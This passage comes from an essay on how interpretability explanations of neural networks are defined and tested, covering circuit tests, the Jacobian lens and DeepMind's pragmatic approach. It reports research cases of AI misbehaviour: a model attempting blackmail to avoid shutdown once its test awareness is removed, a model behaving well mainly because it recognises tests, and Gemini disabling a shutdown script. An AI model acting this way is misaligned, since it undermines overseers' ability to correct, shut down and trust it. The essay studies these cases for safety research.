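The two circuits that failed every test are from GPT-2 small, and the other two published circuits are from much smaller toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the recipient circuit with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

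These circuits are still far from arbitrary. In another test, Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits of various sizes, and both GPT-2 circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Knocking out any of the four published circuits also did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network.

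Passing results need some caution, because a circuit passes when the test finds too little evidence against it. Suppose the model does better than the circuit on 70% of inputs, which is outside the permitted range. The circuit would fail the equivalence test only about 15% of the time with ten inputs, but almost certainly with 1,000. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often bad circuits pass their tests.

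The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit does better than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that is very slightly worse on every input fails, while one that is slightly better on half of the inputs and disastrous on the other half passes. This seems backwards if the circuit is meant to describe what the model does.

Knockouts can mislead too. For both GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with values from similar inputs, but not when they set the activations to zero. They conclude that damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit.

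### What people can do with an explanation

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless to a loan officer. One way to test its usefulness is to show it to people and ask them to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Gao and colleagues did this when they made predictions about nested lists, though they were experts on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with attribution scores were a mechanical version of the same test. The results should be compared with a baseline, such as always predicting a refusal.

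The other way is to test whether an explanation lets an expert notice mistakes, as Barez proposes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. He plans to measure how many errors experts catch and how fast they decide, but the paper is a research agenda and has no results yet.

One of Barez's examples shows why the test needs cases where the researchers know the right answer and not only the expert's opinion. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and a medical AI system suggests a lung infection. An explanation reveals that the system largely ignored the flight. Barez treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis, but many doctors would worry about a blood clot in the lungs, which long flights make more likely and which can kill. The explanation helps by showing that the system neglected the flight, but anyone who then "corrects"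 the system towards jet lag makes it more dangerous.

Researchers can create test cases with a known flaw by planting the flaw themselves. The interpretability company Martian, which is offering a $1 million prize for work in the field, wants more tests on models with implanted secret knowledge. It also objects to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, since the best of several weak methods may still be useless. It cites Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple linear probe on a safety-related classification task. DeepMind then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

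Suppose 40 auditors look for a rule that researchers planted in a bank's network, and half of them get an explanation. Fourteen of the 20 with the explanation find the rule, compared with eight of the 20 without it. If the explanation had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise about 11% of the time. The study also needs networks without a planted rule. If 14 of 20 auditors with explanations also report a flaw in those, the explanations have only made them suspicious. And if the explanation does help, the reason may be its good wording or clear diagram, which a false explanation can also have.

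### Grading a whole method

Someone who uses a method on a new network wants to know how reliable it is in general. The statistician Bin Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, argues that researchers should evaluate methods as a whole and not through isolated examples. Her framework, TRUST, has five tiers of increasing difficulty:

1. Task-Aligned PDR Foundations, where PDR stands for predictive, descriptive and relevance
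2. Rigorous Epistemic Grounding
3. Unifying Semantic Understanding
4. Scope Transferability
5. Targeted Prospective Validation

According to the abstract of her talk, Yu applies the whole framework to one family of methods, iterative random forests, and contrasts this family with methods that fail particular tiers. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees.

The fourth tier seems especially useful, since it presumably requires a method to work outside the setting where its developers first tried it. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, anyone who saw only the GPT-2 results would have trusted two methods that did much worse elsewhere. One scores whole paths through the network. On the recipient task, its circuits had a distance of 0.02 from GPT-2 but 0.57 from Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba for which random circuits scored 0.72. The other did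 very well on most models and tasks but had a distance of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where the original attribution patching had 0.09.

The last tier requires validation in advance, so it should rule out methods that only explain what researchers already know. But Yu helped develop iterative random forests, which suit tabular data. A harder test of the framework would be for people outside her group to grade methods for language models with it and reach similar verdicts. Even then, a good grade doesn't show that any single explanation is correct. A method that finds the true circuit in 95 of 100 networks with planted circuits is wrong about the other five, and it may err more often on a network unlike any of the 100.

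### One definition through all five tests

Under one candidate definition, an explanation of a behaviour is the smallest circuit that gives the same outputs as the network on the chosen inputs when everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

The first test needs a planted network. One described by Méloux and colleagues can be adapted to a bank that refuses a loan to everyone with a missed payment. The input $x$ is 1 for those applicants. The network copies $x$ into two activations, $A$ and $B$, and refuses the loan if either is 1. There are four possible circuits. The empty circuit grants every loan, so it is wrong about everyone with a missed payment. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ always give the right decision. The definition accepts $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ because they are the smallest of these three, and rejects $\{A, B\}$.

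If an engineer relies on the circuit $\{A\}$ and deletes $A$, the bank will still refuse the same people. The search tried every circuit, so a better search could not have helped, and the result counts against the definition. Preferring small circuits doesn't help, nor does any other preference that treats $A$ and $B$ alike.

The definition must also require the circuit to predict the output when someone forces a single activation to 0 or 1. Forcing $B$ to 1 makes the network refuse everyone, but $\{A\}$ still predicts a loan for people without a missed payment. Only $\{A, B\}$ predicts every case correctly, so the revised definition gives a unique and correct answer. It is now ready for the remaining tests, and for trials on harder planted networks and a network trained on the bank's records.

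| Test | Counts against the definition | Counts only against an explanation or the search that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted algorithm | Trying every circuit still gives a wrong answer | The search misses a circuit that meets the definition |
| Random copies | Even the correct circuits in planted networks fit no better than equally small circuits in random copies | The circuit for one trained network fits no better than those in its random copies |
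| Statistical tests | The correct circuit in a planted network fails | The circuit for one trained network contains connections that make no difference |
| Use by people | People with the correct circuit predict decisions and find planted flaws no better than people with nothing | The correct circuit helps people, but the one from the search doesn't |
| Whole method | The definition picks wrong circuits throughout some class of networks | The search works on one model or task and fails on another |

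A random copy of a network also computes something, and a small circuit may describe it correctly. A good fit in random copies therefore doesn't make the definition false, but it means that a good fit is not evidence of a learned mechanism. If a correct circuit doesn't help people, the problem may be how it was presented, so researchers should try more than one presentation before they reject the definition. Even if none of them helps, the definition might still suit engineers.

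The revised definition fails on a slightly larger planted network. Suppose the bank's network has two more activations, $C$ and $D$, which are 0 for all the chosen inputs, and it also refuses anyone for whom both are 1. Forcing only one of them to 1 changes nothing, so the smallest circuit that passes is still $\{A, B\}$. An unusual applicant for whom both are 1 could then be refused even though the explanation rules that out. The definition could require the circuit to predict what happens when any two activations change together, but it could then fail on a planted network that uses three, and testing every combination is infeasible in a large network. How to choose interventions that would distinguish such explanations in large networks is an open problem, according to Méloux and colleagues.

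## Interpretability without an agreed definition

Most interpretability researchers don't start from a definition of explanation. They find something inside a model, change it, and check whether the behaviour changes as they expected. For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked inside Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They found that the model also uses these concepts for much of its silent reasoning.

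### A lens for unspoken words

If a transformer's activations for one token change slightly in a middle layer, the final layer's activations change too, both at that token and at later ones. For tiny changes the effect is proportional, and a table of slopes called a Jacobian matrix describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many positions in a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

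where $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ translates them into the format of the final layer. The model's usual output step then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

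The averaging removes effects that vary with the context. If a change in some direction raises the score of "soccer" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the lens shows no effect. It does show a direction that always raises the score by 1.

Each token has a direction in the activations, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, each multiplied by a non-negative number.

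When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses this concept, the researchers swap it for another. If the activations contain an amount $c_s$ of the spider vector $v_s$ and $c_t$ of the ant vector $v_t$, the swap adds

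$$(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

and leaves everything else alone. The model's answer changes from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, the answer followed the swap in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Another experiment tested whether the J-space is just one of many places where such a swap would work. Gurnee and colleagues estimated each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, and split the estimate into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the J-space part fixed, the success rate fell to 6%. This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model relies on.

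The model doesn't rely on it for everything. If the researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage, it names Victor Hugo when they ask for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But if they ask it to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish.

### Claims that depend on a definition

At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, separates four claims: that the model stores intermediate steps in a kind of working memory, that the lens finds this memory, that the lens is useful for auditing models, and that the memory resembles the brain's "global workspace". He finds the first two persuasive and the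 third partly so, and has no strong opinion on the fourth.

A stricter definition would affect several of the paper's more specific claims. One is that the model answers the spider question in two steps, first finding the animal and then its number of legs. Written as a causal model, this claim has an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70%. Luck can't explain that, because the answer could be almost any word. But the success of a swap doesn't always show that there are two steps. Suppose that the vector for each capital is the vector for its country plus the same "capital city" vector $u$. Then

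$$v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}} = (v_{\text{China}} + u) - (v_{\text{France}} + u) = v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}},$$

so swapping the countries moves the activations in the same direction as swapping the answers. The model might never find the country first.

Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this possibility. Swaps of the intermediate concept take effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%. Nanda repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found that swapping the answer always worked better. If a definition required the two-step account to do better than the one-step account, the two-step account would therefore qualify as an explanation for Claude but not for Qwen, at least on Nanda's questions, which he suspects were too easy.

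The size of the J-space depends on the definition too. The paper acknowledges that its limit on the number of vectors is "somewhat arbitrary", and it uses 10, 16 or 25 in different experiments. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so the same activations can have several descriptions. For example, suppose that in two dimensions "cat" is $(1, 0)$, "dog" is $(0, 1)$ and "pet" is the unit vector halfway between them. The activation $(2, 1)$ is then two parts cat and one part dog, or one part cat and 1.41 parts pet. If only one vector is allowed, the best description is "pet".

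The paper's estimates of capacity differ for a similar reason. They measure different things, so they can all be right. The J-space holds about 25 vectors at a time, counting only those that improve the description more than a random direction would. But when the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words show up anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

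The claim that the J-space serves "flexible" but not "automatic" tasks has a more serious problem. Gurnee and colleagues say it isn't always obvious which tasks are which, and suggest that researchers could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could refute the claim. To test it, researchers would have to sort the tasks before running the experiments.

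Another claim is that many parts of the model can use the same J-space concept. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question. The answer changed correctly in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong vectors for them. Without a required success rate, it's hard to say what result would have counted against the claim.

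The auditing experiments raise a question about what the researchers removed. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs and said the situation was a test in 71% of them. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test had kept the model from attempting blackmail.

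Nanda objects that the edit may only have stopped the model from saying these words, which would change whatever it wrote next. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If staying silent about the test were enough to produce the 7% blackmail rate of the edited runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. This supports Gurnee and colleagues, though runs in which the model happens not to mention a test may differ in other ways.

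The fourth claim shows how an explicit definition can help, because the theory behind it was specific enough to suggest an experiment that could have counted against it. According to global workspace theory, people are conscious of whatever information enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neural version of the theory, expect entry to be sudden and all-or-nothing, which they call ignition. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that the paper hadn't shown this. Anthropic later added an experiment in which the model reads a mixture of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the activations reflect the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they jump to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains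 to be fully demonstrated", and point out that a transformer has no equivalent of the brain's recurrent loops.

### What counts as a replication

Nanda reports that he replicated the paper's "core claims" on Qwen. He found similar but weaker effects when he swapped concepts the model was about to name, and some success when he told it to hold a concept in mind. Two experiments failed, one on rhymes that the model plans in advance and one on arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculates $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, but Nanda couldn't find such intermediate results in Qwen. He thinks the cause could be his own mistakes or a weaker model.

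A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure on a much smaller and older model. This doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who studied large production models and left open whether small ones have a J-space. It doesn't contradict Nanda either, whose core claims don't include the arithmetic result. Until someone specifies which models and tasks the claim covers, any failed replication could fall outside its scope.

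### Choosing problems by their payoff

Google DeepMind's interpretability team responds differently to the lack of a shared definition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and would show progress towards that goal.

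*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 before its release as its main example. The rate of bad behaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction that represents awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The paper argues that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. The auditors could show that the 0% was misleading without fully explaining the model's behaviour.

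The team also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It judged them by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score would make possible. The team learned more by testing the features on practical tasks, such as a classification task where the features did worse than a simple probe. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place.

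Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt said clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This doesn't show how the network weighs two instructions, since a model that obeys whichever instruction is more emphatic would also have complied. But the team wanted to know whether the behaviour was a sign of bad intentions, and either explanation makes that less likely.

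A proxy task is a kind of local definition. It specifies the behaviour, the inputs and the measure of success for one project, and leaves the form of the explanation open. The task can also test understanding itself, as when researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues to find it. The main danger is that people optimise for the task and lose sight of its purpose. For example, a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

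*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that scoring methods on practical tasks will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods carry extra overhead and have to compete with methods that ignore the model's internals, so only work that beats those methods survives. Another critic, in a comment on the DeepMind post, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their work would change the world before they had a theory. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

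### Biology and the case for theory

In *Interpretability*, a talk on his team's work at Anthropic, Batson (2026) compares trained networks to living things. Before training, a network is like a physical system, and physicists' tools such as random matrices describe it well. Training adds quirks of the data and accidents of history, but also robust structures that produce complex behaviour. This would explain why ARC's estimates work best on networks with random weights. The comparison also supports patient observation, since biologists learned much about heredity before anyone knew what genes were made of.

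Batson doesn't think observation is enough. His team can link many phenomena to particular vectors and matrices, but it has no strong theory of how the data, the model and the training procedure produce them. He offers mathematicians a list of open problems and hopes the field will move from "artisanal analysis" to a science of how such structures emerge.

He spoke on 31 August, the first day of a workshop at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at the University of California, Los Angeles. IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026) lists the organisers as Been Kim of Google DeepMind, the statistician Marina Meila, Alexander Oldenziel of the funder Coefficient Giving, and the mathematician Terence Tao. The topics included the limits of interpretability, the structures that arise in networks, and proposals for formalising the field's goals. The workshop also included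 researchers who study how people interact with computers. It ended on 4 September with Tao's *Reflections on the workshop* (2026).

Work on the J-lens already includes the kind of theory that Batson wants. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude that the lens preferentially detects coherent features, roughly those whose small disturbances grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the network. When they varied the features' coherence in artificial tasks, the lens's output changed as they had predicted. They take no position on whether such features form a global workspace.

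Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that the next layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and interpreted this as a sign of broadcasting. But if the lens selects directions with large, consistent effects on later layers, we should expect some amplification. The result would be more convincing if a method that doesn't favour large downstream effects found the same directions.

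Theory can also improve the lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat the lens as a forecast of what the model will say, and find that it can be broken down into a few concepts over a short stretch of text. They used this analysis to modify the lens, and report that the new version is significantly better at finding the right intermediate concepts. DeepMind's team could accept this as a reason to do theory, since the theory helps with a measurable task.

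### Can people grasp the explanations?

A better theory might still produce explanations that nobody can follow. Thomas Fel, who researches vision models, says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* (2026) that he thinks of a model "more as a glass box" because all its numbers are visible, although nobody knows yet what they mean. The stricter definition of a glass box also requires that people understand what they see.

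Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that people can understand how large models work in this way. Their main argument is that an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, and they don't think anyone can compress a huge network that much without losing what makes it work. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, reading the same amount of ordinary text at 300 words a minute, day and night, would take about a thousand years. A long book contains less than a millionth of that text.

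Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is roughly the conjecture that people can come to understand the explanations that networks contain. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. ARC's conjecture that explanations always exist does not require that people can understand them.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a model as a whole may have no short explanation even if many of its behaviours do. For example, a model might memorise the birthdays of a million people born in the same century. Each date takes about 15 bits, so a complete account of what the model says about birthdays needs about 15 million bits, or nearly two megabytes. That account can't be shortened, because the dates follow no pattern. How the model answers a birthday question might still fit in a sentence that leaves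 out the dates themselves: it recognises the name, looks up the date and copies it to the output.

A single behaviour can be impossible to compress into a short explanation too. Suppose a model decides whether to approve one applicant's loan by adding up 10,000 unrelated contributions of equal size, about half of them negative. The total will typically be about 100 times as large as a single contribution. Ten contributions can therefore explain at most a tenth of that total, and a different ten would be just as reasonable to choose.

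The J-space is evidence that some interesting behaviours can be summarised even though nobody can read the whole model. For example, the three numbers 21, 42 and 49 summarise how Opus 4.5 solves an arithmetic problem. But in these cases the model works through a few steps that people have names for. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and the model can classify the sentiment of a text or judge its grammar almost as well without it. The successes may come from the part of the model that is easiest to put into words.

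People can also learn new concepts, so an explanation doesn't have to use words they already have. However, the J-lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. Some of the model's other concepts may have no name at all, and hope of explaining them depends on whether people could learn them from examples and experiments.

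The compression argument is a weak objection to an explanation of why a model disabled a shutdown script. It is a much stronger objection to a guarantee that the model will never deceive anyone, because such a guarantee has to cover every possible conversation. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to provide one. A well-practised kind of deception might bypass the J-space, as ordinary grammar does.

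### What a definition could do for a team

A team that finds a J-space could use a definition to write down what it claims before it runs the next experiment. It could write, for example, "In Sonnet 4.5, on two-step questions whose intermediate concept is a single token, swapping that concept changes the answer to the one that fits the new concept in at least 60% of new questions, and this works in earlier layers than swapping the answer does." Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that this claim would pass. The same claim about Qwen would fail on Nanda's data. The Sonnet 4.5 claim doesn't cover GPT-2, so a failure there wouldn't count for or against it. The team could add that an untrained copy of the model must fail the same test.

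A definition also lets researchers compare methods, though the choice of definition can decide which method comes out ahead. The tuned lens, an older method, is trained to predict the model's final output from its middle layers, so it has an advantage if a good reading is one that predicts the output. The J-lens does better if the reading should show what the model is computing at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

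Deciding when to stop is harder. DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and advises against extending an exploration more than once if it hasn't led to a proxy task. This helps researchers decide when to give up, but not when an explanation is complete. In the two-step experiments on Sonnet 4.5, three swaps in ten failed. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some of the failures involve concepts without a single-token name. That may well be true, but a team could explain away any failure this way. A team could instead agree in advance to stop once its explanation predicts, at a set rate on new questions, which swaps will fail. The paper offers a starting point, since swaps fail more often when the original concept is only weakly present in the lens.

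Fixing a definition too early can lead researchers to measure the wrong quantity precisely. For months, DeepMind's team guided its work by the reconstruction score for sparse autoencoders, which was exact and easy to compare but was a weak indicator of whether the features were useful.

Settling on a definition early can also exclude discoveries. While replicating the J-lens, Nanda and two younger researchers noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in Qwen's middle layers. The tokens appeared on puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry, where it was unclear what kind of text the model was reading. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model got worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the nutritional value of eggs. The results are preliminary, and pushing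 activations in this way can simply damage a model. But if they hold up, the tokens represent something the model is about to do, not a fact it has worked out. A definition that limited explanations to intermediate results, such as "spider" or 42, would have excluded them.
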